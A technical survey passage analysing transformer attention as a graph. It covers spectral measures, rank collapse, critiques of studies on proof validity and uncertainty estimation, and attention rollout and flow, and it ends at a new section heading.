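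An input-dependent graph can still have a global Lipschitz bound. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, used the same projection for queries and keys, and made a small change to the values. The resulting attention is Lipschitz, with a constant that grows no faster than about √N log N. Its weights still depend on the input, so standard attention lacks a global bound because of its dot-product scores, not because of input-dependence alone.

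### Designs between the two extremes

Many architectures fall between a fixed graph and full attention. The table compares how they mix information between nodes and omits the nonlinear steps that follow.

| Design | What sets an edge's weight | Mixing linear in the signal after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | The given graph | Yes |
| Covariance network | Covariances in a data sample | Yes |
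| Edge-varying filter | Learned numbers for each edge | Yes |
| Graph attention network (GAT), GATv2 | Node features, on the given edges only | No |
| Graphormer | Node features and distance in the given graph | No |
| Full attention | Node features, including positional encodings | No |

A covariance network estimates its shift operator from a sample and then applies the same matrix to every signal. Although the operator comes from data, it does not change with the input, so all the guarantees for a fixed S hold.

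Edge-varying filters have much more freedom because they replace the repeated S with a series of learned matrices, which can be non-zero only on the diagonal and where the graph has edges (Isufi, Gama and Ribeiro, 2020, *EdgeNets*). With K shifts on a graph of N nodes and M edges, one filter has K(M + N) + N learned parameters. These parameters belong to particular edges, so the model can handle new signals on the same graph but not a new graph. Full attention instead learns a rule for computing weights, which it can apply to any set of positions.

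*Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (2020) classifies graph attention as an edge-varying filter, and Isufi, Gama and Ribeiro describe a graph attention network (GAT) as a graph convolution on a graph learned from the features in each layer. Both descriptions apply to one input at a time, because a GAT computes new weights when the signal changes, while an edge-varying filter keeps the same ones.

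Gao and colleagues prove stability bounds for this whole family of designs. The bounds are tighter for designs with less freedom, such as GCNs, than for GATs or general edge-varying filters, because the extra weights need not share eigenvectors with S. Their proofs treat attention weights as entries in parameter matrices, within a filter that is linear in x, and cover a damaged or misestimated graph but not the changes in weights that a new signal causes.

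Input-dependent weights do not always let each node rank its neighbours differently. A GAT scores node j for node i by adding a number computed from i to a number computed from j, then applying an increasing nonlinear function. The number from i is the same for every j, so all receiving nodes rank their shared neighbours in the same order. GATv2, a later revision, applies the nonlinear function before the last learned projection, which lets the ranking depend on the receiving node. Dot-product attention also allows this, because reversing the sign of a query reverses its ranking of a given set of keys.

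Graphormer adds a learned number to each score before the softmax. The number depends on the length of the shortest path between the two nodes in a given graph. If all these numbers were zero, the graph would have no effect on the scores. If they were minus infinity for every two distinct nodes not joined by an edge, each node could attend only to itself and its neighbours, as in a GAT.

A trained head can behave like a fixed operator even though its architecture allows the weights to depend on the input. Some heads in language models put nearly all their weight on the previous position, whatever the tokens are. The attention matrix of such a head approximates the delay, except at the first position, which can attend only to itself under a causal mask. For the values (1, 0, 2), a perfect previous-position head outputs (1, 1, 0), whereas the delay outputs (0, 1, 0).

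The approximation can also get worse later in a sequence. Suppose a head scores the previous position at 5 and every other allowed position at 0. The previous position gets a weight of 0.987 at step 3 but only 0.129 at step 1,000, where 999 other positions share the rest. One should therefore check a head's matrix on many inputs, and at both early and late positions, before treating the head as a delay.

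### A traffic forecasting test

Roy and colleagues built a model that combines a lasting graph with one computed from the signal. Their Graph Variate Neural Network (GVNN) has a node for each channel, such as a road sensor, and at time t it uses the operator

Ω(t) = W∘J(t),

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. W is the lasting support, which can be fixed or learned. J(t) compares the channels at that moment, for example by the squared difference between their values.

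They tested it on PEMS-BAY, six months of traffic speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model saw 30 minutes of data and forecast the speeds 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Model | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVNN, fixed W | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GVNN, learned W | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Transformer | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
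| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The main text says that the fixed W came from the road network, but an appendix says that it contained correlations between sensors, so it is unclear whether the experiment shows a weakness of using the road network or of using correlations. The transformer was also small, with two layers of one head each.

The comparison is weak evidence about input-dependence, because both GVNNs include J(t). Learning W, which stays fixed after training, lowered the error from 0.70 to 0.17. Measuring what J(t) contributes would require a model with a learned W and no J(t). The closest evidence comes from three simulated chaotic systems, where a recurrent graph network also learned its support. The GVNN had a lower error than this network in eight of nine comparisons, but the two models differ in other ways too.

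Roy and colleagues also claim that transformers are GVNNs "and vice versa". Both multiply a signal by a matrix computed from it, but the matrices connect different things. A GVNN connects channels at the same time step and mixes time steps with a learned matrix that does not depend on the input. A transformer over a time series connects time steps with input-dependent weights and mixes channels with fixed learned projections. The GVNN graph therefore has no edges across time, such as one from 6 pm yesterday to 6 pm today. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and suggest adding temporal attention after the GVNN graph.

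The paper's theorem that a GVNN layer is "globally Lipschitz" also depends on holding the graph fixed. Its proof compares two signals using the same Ω(t), although each signal would produce its own. With two channels, W_12 = 1 and values of s and 0, the squared difference is s², so the second channel receives s² × s = s³. Doubling s multiplies this by eight, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all s. In the experiments, normalising the inputs and the operator limits this growth, but neither step is part of the theorem.

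### Edges that carry matrices

In a transformer, the signal at each position is a vector, and a head transforms the vectors as well as weighting them. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents both steps in the graph. It multiplies a head's value projection by its part of the layer's output projection to get one matrix, M. Position j sends x_j M to position i with weight A_ij, and M is the same for every edge in the head.

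For a layer with H heads, they derive a single graph that reproduces the attention output exactly. The weight of each edge is the average of A_ij over the heads, and the edge carries the matrix

O_ij = Σ_h A_ij^(h) M_h / Σ_h A_ij^(h),

an average of the heads' matrices weighted by how much each head uses that edge. Multiplying the graph's output by H gives the layer's output.

Layers that look the same after plain averaging can have different edge matrices. Suppose one layer has two heads that each attend to a single step, and another has two heads that both divide their attention equally between those steps. In the first layer, the edge from step 1 carries M_1 and the edge from step 2 carries M_2, while in the second, both edges carry (M_1 + M_2)/2. The drawback is that the matrices are large, with nearly 17 million entries each in a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers.

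The paper's title refers to the connection Laplacian, which measures how far each node's vector is from the average of its neighbours' vectors after a matrix on each edge has transformed them. Its classical theory requires the edge weights to balance in both directions. It also requires the matrices to preserve lengths and angles, with the matrix for one direction undoing the matrix for the other. Attention generally meets neither condition. A causal mask makes balance impossible if every position must have nonzero weight, because no edge between different positions has a partner in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues therefore call the general case a "connection walk" and reserve the term Laplacian for special cases.

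The paper also measures how close the edge matrices of trained models come to preserving lengths and angles, up to an overall scale. In the middle layers, the score (0 is perfect) fell from 0.096 in GPT-2 Small to 0.065 in GPT-2 XL and 0.057 in Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that larger models learn more rigid transformations.

The score is weak evidence for that conclusion because it averages the error over all d² entries of a d × d matrix, so it tends to shrink as the vectors get longer. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a matrix that erased half the dimensions and kept the other half unchanged would score about 0.016, better than any model in the study. GPT-2 Small has vectors of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 XL has vectors of 1,600. At the same relative error, that difference alone would lower the score from 0.096 to about 0.067, nearly all of the observed drop. The algebra that turns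 a layer into one graph does not depend on these measurements.

### Are transformers graph neural networks?

The claim in the title of Joshi's paper is exact as algebra after a small change to the messages. He defines a message from j to i as a function of the vectors at those two nodes. An attention weight does not fit this definition, because its denominator includes the scores of all the other positions. Each position can instead send two things, exp(score) times its value and exp(score) alone. The receiver sums each kind and divides the first total by the second. At step 3 of the running example, the totals are 116.6 and 62.99, and their ratio is 1.851. Attention is then ordinary message passing, with the division as part of the update.

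The equivalence is less informative than it sounds, because the graph is complete. Relabelling the nodes of a complete graph leaves it unchanged, so its edges cannot distinguish one position from another. Filters on it are correspondingly limited. If S has ones everywhere except on the diagonal, then

S² = (N − 2)S + (N − 1)I,

and every higher power also reduces to a combination of S and I. A graph filter of any order can therefore give each node only a multiple of its own value plus a multiple of the sum of all the values. Everything else that attention does comes from its computed weights. A causal mask adds information about order, but nothing about the particular text.

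Joshi presents the lack of a prescribed graph as an advantage. A transformer can learn which elements are related, even when nobody knows the right graph in advance or when a sparse one would leave out important connections. He gives the example of proteins, whose folded shape depends on interactions between distant parts of the chain. Positional encodings supply "hints" about order or structure without forcing the model to follow them, and he cites evidence that large transformers can learn preferences such as locality from data. He also describes transformers as graph neural networks "winning the hardware lottery" because, he argues, dense matrix multiplication suits current hardware much better than sparse message passing.

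This is a good defence of transformers as a design, but it relies on the encodings and the learned weights to supply the structure. Results about graph neural networks that depend on which nodes have edges, such as how many steps information needs to cross a sparse network, barely apply to a graph in which every pair of nodes is one step apart. Learning about a particular text or time series requires measuring the attention weights that the model computes for it.

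## Measuring the spectrum of an attention graph

A head that reads 1,000 tokens under a causal mask produces about half a million weights, too many to inspect one by one. Some researchers summarise them with a few numbers taken from the spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights. The meaning of those numbers depends on which matrix is used. It may be the attention matrix A itself, a symmetric version of it or a product such as AᵀA.

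### Eigenvalues of a causal matrix

The eigenvalues of a causal A are the attention weights of each position on itself. In the running example, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.867. They don't depend on how the rest of the attention is distributed. For example, step 3 places weight 0.117 on step 1 and 0.016 on step 2, and swapping those two weights would change the head's output but not the eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues do determine what happens if one applies the same matrix over and over. Each row of A sums to 1, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. Step 1 attends only to itself and keeps its value. At every application, step 2's gap from step 1 halves, and step 3's new gap is 0.867 of its old one plus 0.016 of step 2's. Starting from x = (1, 0, 2), the values are:

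| Applications of A | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.851 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.730 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.229 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

All three steps converge to the same value at a rate set by the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.867. In signal-processing terms, repeated averaging is a low-pass filter because it keeps the constant part of a signal and removes the variation. Wi and colleagues state a theorem that, for softmax matrices without a mask, the high-frequency part of the signal becomes negligible relative to the low-frequency part as the matrix is applied more times.

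The theorem as stated covers every signal, but it has exceptions. Suppose two positions each give themselves a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The signal (1, −1) becomes (0.4, −0.4), then (0.16, −0.16). It shrinks towards zero without getting any smoother. Such exceptions occur only when there is an exact cancellation, so the theorem is still a good guide to what usually happens.

### Rank collapse

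A real model computes new weights in every layer instead of applying one fixed matrix 50 times, but the values can still converge. Under a causal mask, position i's new gap from the first position is a weighted sum of the old gaps, and the first position's gap is zero. If every position puts at least a weight δ on the first one (0.117 in the example), each layer multiplies the largest gap by at most 1 − δ, however the other weights change.

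Once all positions hold the same vector, the matrix of vectors has rank 1 because its rows are identical. Ali and colleagues prove that a stack of attention layers with shared weights and no value projection converges to rank 1 or less. However, their proof raises a single attention matrix to a power, which treats the graph as fixed.

The best-known result is by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021). According to Choi and colleagues' summary, a transformer without residual paths and MLPs tends towards a rank-1 output. The 2021 paper's title gives the rate as doubly exponential in depth. A rough calculation for attention without a mask shows how the collapse can speed up. If the vectors differ by a small amount ε, the rows of A differ by about ε², because two rows differ only if both the queries and the keys differ. The outputs then differ by about ε³. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1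 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two.

Residual paths change this a lot. Suppose a layer computes x + vAx, where the single number v stands in for the value projection. The layer multiplies an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ by 1 + vλ:

| v | λ = 1 (constant signal) | λ = 0.867 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.867 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.75 |

With v = 1, the constant part grows fastest. The slowest-fading variation shrinks relative to it by about 7% per layer, compared with 13% without the residual path. With v = −0.5, the constant part fades fastest, and the same attention matrix sharpens differences. Whether a transformer smooths its input therefore depends on its learned values as well as its attention weights. Choi and colleagues report a similar finding by Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) that transformers are not inherently low-pass filters.

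The MLP can also separate two vectors that have become nearly equal, but not two identical ones, because it applies the same function at every position.

### Adding filter terms

Tokens grow more similar in deep layers, which researchers call over-smoothing. One correction, by Ali and colleagues, subtracts 1/n from every weight, where n is the number of positions, so that each row sums to 0 and a signal that is the same at every position becomes 0. In an image model trained only to classify, this raised the score of the last layer's object-location maps from 28.1 to 56.1. The method can't be applied directly to causal models, because it would give later positions, which should have a weight of 0, a weight of −1/n.

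The filter that Choi and colleagues built from powers of A multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by w_0 + w_1 λ + w_K λ^K. With suitable learned coefficients, the filter can preserve variation that plain attention would average away. They replaced attention with it in several existing models:

| Model and measure | Plain attention | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 12 layers, image classification accuracy | 79.8% | 81.1% |
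| DeiT-S, 24 layers, image classification accuracy | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| BERT, average score on language understanding | 82.51 | 83.58 |
| Speech transformer, word error rate (lower is better) | 11.02% | 10.30% |
| GPT-2, average perplexity (lower is better) | 18.806 | 18.764 |

The image result is the most convincing. The filter added at most 72 parameters to the 12-layer model, which then beat the plain 24-layer model. Three other remedies for over-smoothing reached between 80.4% and 80.9% at 12 layers. Choi and colleagues also found that token similarity rose more slowly with depth with the filter.

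GPT-2, the causal language model, improved by only about 0.2%. That may mean over-smoothing matters less there, but Choi and colleagues only fine-tuned GPT-2, whereas they trained the image models from scratch. The gains also do not prove that over-smoothing limited the original models, because the new filter lets a token draw on two-step paths within one layer, which could help for other reasons.

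### The Laplacian recipe

Most spectral studies of trained language models do not use the eigenvalues of A. They use the Laplacian L = D − W, where W is the symmetrised attention matrix averaged over a layer's heads and D contains the row sums of W. For a signal x,

xᵀLx = Σ_{i<j} W_ij (x_i − x_j)².

This sum, the Dirichlet energy, is small when positions joined by heavy edges have similar values. A constant signal has zero energy, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In the running example the other two are 0.095 and 0.538. The graph Fourier transform splits x = (1, 0, 2) into the three eigenvectors, and its energy, the sum of its squared values, divides as follows:

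| Laplacian eigenvalue | Share of x's energy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.095 | 33% |
| 0.538 | 7% |

The usual measures follow from these numbers:

- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.095. It is 0 if the graph falls into separate pieces and low if only weak edges join two parts.
- Smoothness is 1 minus the Dirichlet energy divided by its largest possible value for a signal of that size. Here it is 1 − 0.340/2.689, or 0.873.
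- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of energy on the upper half of the eigenvalues, here 40%.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ p log p over the energy shares p, here 0.85. Its exponential, 2.35, is an effective number of eigenvectors in use.

In a transformer, the full vectors at each position take the place of x, so only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone. The other measures can change because the vectors changed. Adding 10 to all three values in the example raises smoothness to 0.998 and lowers the HFER to 0.5%, even though the graph and the differences between positions stay the same.

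The Fiedler value doesn't count self-attention, because self-loops cancel in the Laplacian. It is low in the example mainly because step 3 attends mostly to itself. When x_1 changes from 1 to 3, step 3 shifts its attention to step 1 and the Fiedler value rises to 0.310.

Symmetrising also discards the direction of each edge, which can make very different heads look alike. A head that always attends to the first token copies one value to every position, while a head that attends evenly to every token the mask allows computes a running average. For any sequence of three or more tokens, both have a Fiedler value of exactly 0.5.

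The matrix D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of A's column sums, preserves the direction of attention if A is not symmetrised. Under a causal mask this matrix is triangular, so each eigenvalue is the total attention that a position receives from the others. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.617, 0.016 and 0.

The Fiedler value also depends on sequence length. Symmetrising the attention matrix of a head that always attends to the previous position gives a path graph, whose Fiedler value is 1 − cos(π/n) for n tokens. This is about 0.0005 for 100 tokens and 0.000005 for 1,000, even though the head behaves the same way. A study that compares correct and incorrect answers therefore has to rule out that one group is longer.

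### Telling valid proofs from invalid ones

Noël's *Geometry of Reason* applies the recipe to 454 mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. Seven language models read the proofs, and a threshold on one measure in one layer then classified each proof as valid or invalid. The measure was usually the HFER, which was lower for valid proofs. Accuracy depended heavily on how Noël chose the threshold:

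| Choice of threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same proofs used for scoring | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation, which also chose the measure and layer | 82.8–85.9% |
| On separate validation proofs | 73.6–83.5% |
| On Llama-3.1-8B, then applied to three other models | 48.9–52.4% |
| No threshold: always answering "invalid" | about 57% |

The ranges in the second and third rows are the fair estimates for a model with some labelled proofs. Using a threshold from another model is worse than always answering "invalid". Noël estimates that a new model needs about 50 labelled examples.

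A more serious problem is that people wrote all 154 of the proofs originally labelled valid and language models wrote all 300 of those labelled invalid, so a classifier could succeed by recognising who wrote a proof. As a check, Noël corrupted 40 of the human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In the smallest Llama model, the HFER of the last layer separated the corrupted proofs from the valid ones by 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 2.66 for the valid and invalid proofs in the main comparison. Some of the original gap may therefore come from authorship, although the corrupted proofs may also contain subtler errors than the model-written ones. Deleting steps also changes a proof's length.

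Noël also relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid after the spectral classifier disagreed with Lean. Some were sound proofs that Lean had rejected because of a timeout or a missing import. But in an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 13.7% were incomplete, with output acknowledging failure, and only 64.8% were classed as logically sound in the paper. Changing labels because the classifier disagrees with them, then scoring the classifier on the new labels, overstates its performance.

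Noël's results do not rule out the possibility that the method relies on proof length. Noël concludes that it does not, because accuracy was between 91.1% and 97.8% across five length groups. But if most short proofs were valid and most long ones invalid, a rule based only on length would also do well in each group, and Noël does not compare the method with such a rule. The separation also weakened from 6.69 standard deviations for proofs with a single command to 1.31 for those with seven or more.

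A proof-search test gives better evidence, because Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the candidates, 16 for each problem. Noël picked the candidate with the best HFER, which was correct for 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% when picking by the model's log-probability and 22.4% when picking at random. Combining HFER with log-probability gave 37.1%. HFER evidently adds useful information, but Noël describes it as a correlational diagnostic and does not settle why it works.

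Some of the published values cannot come from the published formulas. Smoothness as defined must lie between 0 and 1, yet the paper reports averages of −0.144 and 1.012. Under a causal mask, no other token attends to the last one, so after symmetrising, the last token's edges to other tokens have a total weight of at most 0.5. This limits the Fiedler value to n/(2(n − 1)). The reported average of 0.547 for valid human proofs would therefore need texts of about 11 tokens or fewer, but four-fifths of the proofs in the study have at least 50. The code probably applies a normalisation that the formulas omit, so it is a better starting point for anyone reusing the thresholds.

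### Separating spread from concentration

Another approach leaves A directed and uses its singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which A can stretch a signal. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, prove that it is always at least 1, and equals 1 only if each column of A sums to 1, as each row does. In the running example, it is about 1.16. Ali and colleagues give it as 1 in their account of over-smoothing. This is wrong for most attention matrices, but their proof relies on eigenvalues instead.

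The stretching comes from columns with a large total weight. If all n positions attend only to the first, the largest singular value is √n and the others are 0. A large singular value can therefore mean that a head attends mostly to an attention sink (a position that draws attention regardless of its content) and passes on almost no information about the other tokens.

Viganò and colleagues correct for this by weighting each input position by the average attention it receives and weighting all output positions equally. In the example, the input weights are 0.539, 0.172 and 0.289, so the weighted mean of the values (1, 0, 2) is 1.117, the same as the plain mean of the head's outputs. With these weights, the constant signal always has an eigenvalue of 1 and no signal can grow. The remaining eigenvalues, 0.814 and 0.319 in the example, limit how much variation around the mean the head preserves,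 here to at most √0.814, or 90%, of its original size.

They summarise the eigenvalues with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / (n Σλ²),

which is 0.86 in the example and 1/n for a head that attends only to the first position. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 inputs, the ratio depended less on sinks than most of the alternatives did. A version without the constant signal also tracked the diversity of the heads' outputs more closely.

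Viganò and colleagues then use the ratio to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. In each middle layer, they pick the head with the broadest spectrum over the generated tokens. At each new token t, they update a confidence score:

c_t = 0.2 p_t + 0.8 s_t c_(t−1),

where p_t is the probability that the model gave the token and s_t is the participation ratio. Low ratios make earlier confidence fade. The final score averages log-confidence over the answer and takes the most uncertain layer. They measured how well the scores identify which answers to reject, with higher numbers better:

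| Estimator, Llama-3.1-8B | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, weighted by attention received | 0.383 | 0.507 |
| Participation ratio, equal weights | 0.366 | 0.420 |
| Same update with attention to the previous token | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| Same update with Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.328 | 0.410 |
| Perplexity | 0.296 | 0.456 |
| Best method that compares ten sampled answers | 0.421 | 0.386 |

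The rows that share an update rule differ only in the attention measure, so comparing them shows the effect of that measure. The new weighting clearly helps on summaries but only slightly on questions. Viganò and colleagues took the factor of 0.2 and the choice of layers from an earlier method and did not tune them on these tests. They also ran the estimator on Qwen2.5-7B. The estimator can rank answers without a threshold, but a user who wants to reject some answers still has to choose a threshold.

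Length is again a possible confounder. The participation ratio divides by the number of tokens, n, so a head with 20 equally active directions scores 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. Confidence may therefore fall in a long document even if nothing has gone wrong. The main comparison does not include a baseline that uses length alone.

The Laplacian row uses an adapted version of a measure that Binkowski and colleagues (2025) introduced for detecting hallucinations. The measure is tested inside another group's update rule, so the score does not measure how well the original detector works. Viganò and colleagues also cite a detector by Bazarova and colleagues (2025) based on topological divergence, which compares the shapes of attention graphs, but they leave it out of this comparison. The score and the citation are not enough to judge whether either detector controls for length or transfers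 between models.

### Changing the input and holding length fixed

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the length problem by comparing inputs with the same number of tokens. The inputs, given to Llama-3.2-3B, were sequences of three-digit numbers separated by commas. Some sequences were constant, some repeated after 2 to 64 numbers, and some came from chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but never settle into a repeating pattern. The ten families had 20 sequences each, measured at 20 lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens.

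With enough context, chaotic sequences had lower Fiedler values, higher HFERs and energy spread over more eigenvectors than constant or repeating ones. The Fiedler values for sequences with periods of 32 and 64 at first followed those for chaotic sequences, then began to rise at 300 and 400 tokens. One cycle of 64 numbers takes 128 tokens including commas, so the model had seen a few repetitions by then.

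Shuffling the numbers within each sequence greatly reduced the differences between families. The shuffled sequences contained the same tokens, so the order of the numbers must have mattered. The graph itself mattered less, since Bao and colleagues found the same broad trends using only the concentration of attention, and using only the variation of the hidden vectors along the sequence. The graph measures did separate the families more clearly. The trends also held in other Llama models and in Phi-4 and SmolLM3, but the values differed, which is consistent with Noël's finding that thresholds did not transfer between models.

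These results suggest another confound for error detectors. The model forecast the chaotic sequences worst, so in data pooled from all ten families, a low Fiedler value would predict a large forecasting error simply because it identifies chaotic input. A fair test would compare good and bad forecasts within one family at one length. Bao and colleagues do not claim a causal link. When they skipped individual layers, the damage to chaotic forecasts only partly matched the spectral measures.

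*Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) also controls for length, using 200 pairs of active and passive sentences in each of ten languages. In layer 2 of Phi-3-mini, the reported Fiedler value fell from about 0.90 for active English sentences to 0.14 for passive ones, but barely changed in the other nine languages. The 0.90 is again above the maximum possible under the stated formula, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The paper also concludes that the main differences between languages are more closely related to how densely the tokeniser splits the text than to the language itself.

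To test whether low connectivity caused Phi-3-mini's trouble, Noël added the average difference between active and passive sentences to the model's vectors in layer 2. This restored 36.2% of the lost connectivity and lowered perplexity by 9.5%. The same treatment restored only 1.3% in a Llama model, which had hardly any loss to repair, yet lowered its perplexity by 26.8%. Noël attributes the two improvements to different mechanisms. But if the treatment can help a model without changing its connectivity, the improvement in Phi-3-mini is weak evidence that low connectivity was the cause.

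## Following paths through several layers

The edges of an attention matrix connect the vectors that enter its layer. After the first layer, each vector can combine information from several tokens. If position 3 attends to position 2 in the second layer, it also receives information that position 2 received from other positions in the first. Tracing an output back to the input tokens therefore means following paths through the graphs of all the layers.

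### Why a product of matrices adds up paths

Take a model that has only attention, with one head per layer and no residual paths, MLPs or rescaling. Its first two layers compute

X₂ = A₂X₁W₂ = A₂A₁X₀W₁W₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the value projections. The attention matrices mix positions, and the value projections mix the numbers within each vector. The product A₂A₁ thus contains all the mixing between positions, and its entries are

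(A₂A₁)_ij = Σ_k (A₂)_ik (A₁)_kj.

Each term is the product of the two edge weights along one path, which runs from j to k in the first layer and from k to i in the second. The sum covers every possible intermediate node k.

In the running example, where x = (1, 0, 2), suppose that both layers use the same matrix A. A real second layer would compute new weights, but holding A fixed makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Three paths lead from step 1 to step 3:

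| Path | Weights | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 1 × 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.5 × 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.117 × 0.867 | 0.102 |

They add up to 0.227, so step 1's share of step 3 nearly doubles from its one-layer value of 0.117. Each row of the product still sums to 1.

Under a causal mask, a path can only stay at a position or move to a later one. In their proofs, Wu and colleagues count the paths from position j to position i, which with T layers is the number of ways to choose i − j items from T − 1 + i − j. A 12-layer model has one path from position 100 to itself, 12 paths from position 99 to position 100, and more than 400 trillion from position 1 to position 100. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices adds up the weights of all these paths without listing them. Most of the paths have tiny weights, but early tokens have so many more of them that position matters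 a great deal in deep models.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned the path idea into two algorithms. The first, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all the heads to get one matrix A.
2. Replace A with R = ½I + ½A, where the identity matrix I stands for the residual path.
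3. Multiply the matrices R from the last layer back to the first. Row i of the product lists each input token's share of position i.

The halves come from a simplification. If a layer adds AX to the old vectors X, it computes (I + A)X, and the rows of I + A sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2. This ignores the value projection and treats the old vectors and the attention update as equally important. In the example,

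R² = ¼I + ½A + ¼A²,

so step 1's share of step 3 is ½ × 0.117 + ¼ × 0.227, or 0.115. That is about half the share without the residual path.

The second algorithm, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds how much could pass between a position in a later layer and one input token without exceeding any edge's capacity. Each path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows. With half-and-half mixing, the three paths from step 1 to step 3 carry 0.059, 0.008 and 0.059, for a total of 0.125. These flows can be added because no two of the paths share an edge. In deeper models, paths do share edges, and the algorithm has to divide the capacity between them.

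| Share of step 3 after two layers | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, attention only | 0.227 | 0.022 | 0.751 | 1 |
| Rollout, half-and-half | 0.115 | 0.013 | 0.871 | 1 |
| Flow, half-and-half | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.933 | 1.075 |

The flows need not sum to 1 because each one comes from a separate calculation.

Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put the computation on the order of dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, these expressions come to 12 million and 144 trillion. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method of explanation, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

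To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should be singular. The model was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores of the position that makes the prediction:

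| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Following paths clearly helped in the later layers, where raw attention was nearly uniform. But the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well as the best result from rollout or flow. The benefit of these methods also depended on the model. In a DistilBERT model that classified sentence sentiment, none of raw attention, rollout or flow correlated above 0.14 with input gradients, another measure of importance.

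Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warn that in causal models both methods will favour early tokens, and recommend first correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

### Why attention alone collapses onto the first token

Wu and colleagues proved that this bias toward early tokens becomes total in the limit for attention-only models with one head per layer and no positional encodings. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every position approaches 1, whatever the text is. The first token is the centre node of the causal graph.

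The theorem assumes limits on the size of the query and key projections and of the product of the value projections over any number of layers. Together, these limits keep the scores within a fixed range, so softmax gives every allowed edge a weight of at least some ε > 0, which is the same in all layers. The rest of the proof applies the rank collapse argument to shares instead of values. Each layer multiplies the largest share that any position gets from tokens other than the first by at most 1 − ε. If every layer in the running example used the same A, step 1's share of step 3 would be 75% after 10 layers and 99.9% after 50.

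The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. If the scores in a row differ by up to 10 and the text has 1,000 tokens, softmax guarantees each edge a weight of only about 1 in 22 million. Collapse is typically much faster. Suppose every position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. A path traced backwards then lands, on average, halfway between its current position and the first, so its expected distance from the first token halves at each layer. For a path starting at position 256, that distance falls below one position after eight layers.

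The centre nodes depend on the mask. With a sliding window, the weight still collapses onto the first token, but that token's information needs several layers to reach the end of the text. For 10,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, it needs three layers. If all positions, including the first K, can attend to all of the first K tokens, the weight collapses onto those K tokens as a group, and each keeps a share.

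Positional encodings can pull the other way. ALiBi, a common encoding, subtracts from each score a penalty of m for every position of distance, so each head favours recent tokens. Over t + 1 layers, Wu and colleagues show that a token x positions back has a share proportional to

(number of paths) × e^(−mx),

up to constant factors. More distant tokens have more paths but a larger penalty, and the two effects balance near x = t/(e^m − 1). With the m of about 0.223 that they used in their experiments, the peak is about 4 tokens back in a two-layer model and 20 tokens back in a six-layer one. The constant factors make these distances approximate. RoPE, an encoding that rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis.

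Their experiments used small models that had to find a matching item among eight and report its label. In models with ALiBi and no residual paths, two layers gave an accuracy 7.3 percentage points higher when the right item came last than when it came first. With six layers, accuracy was 1.4 points higher when it came first, which agrees with the theory. But in models with residual paths and no positional encoding, the advantage of coming first fell from 26.6 points with two layers to 13.8 with six. The theorem doesn't cover residual paths, and large language models, which all have them, do not come to depend only on their first token.

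### Measuring the residual path

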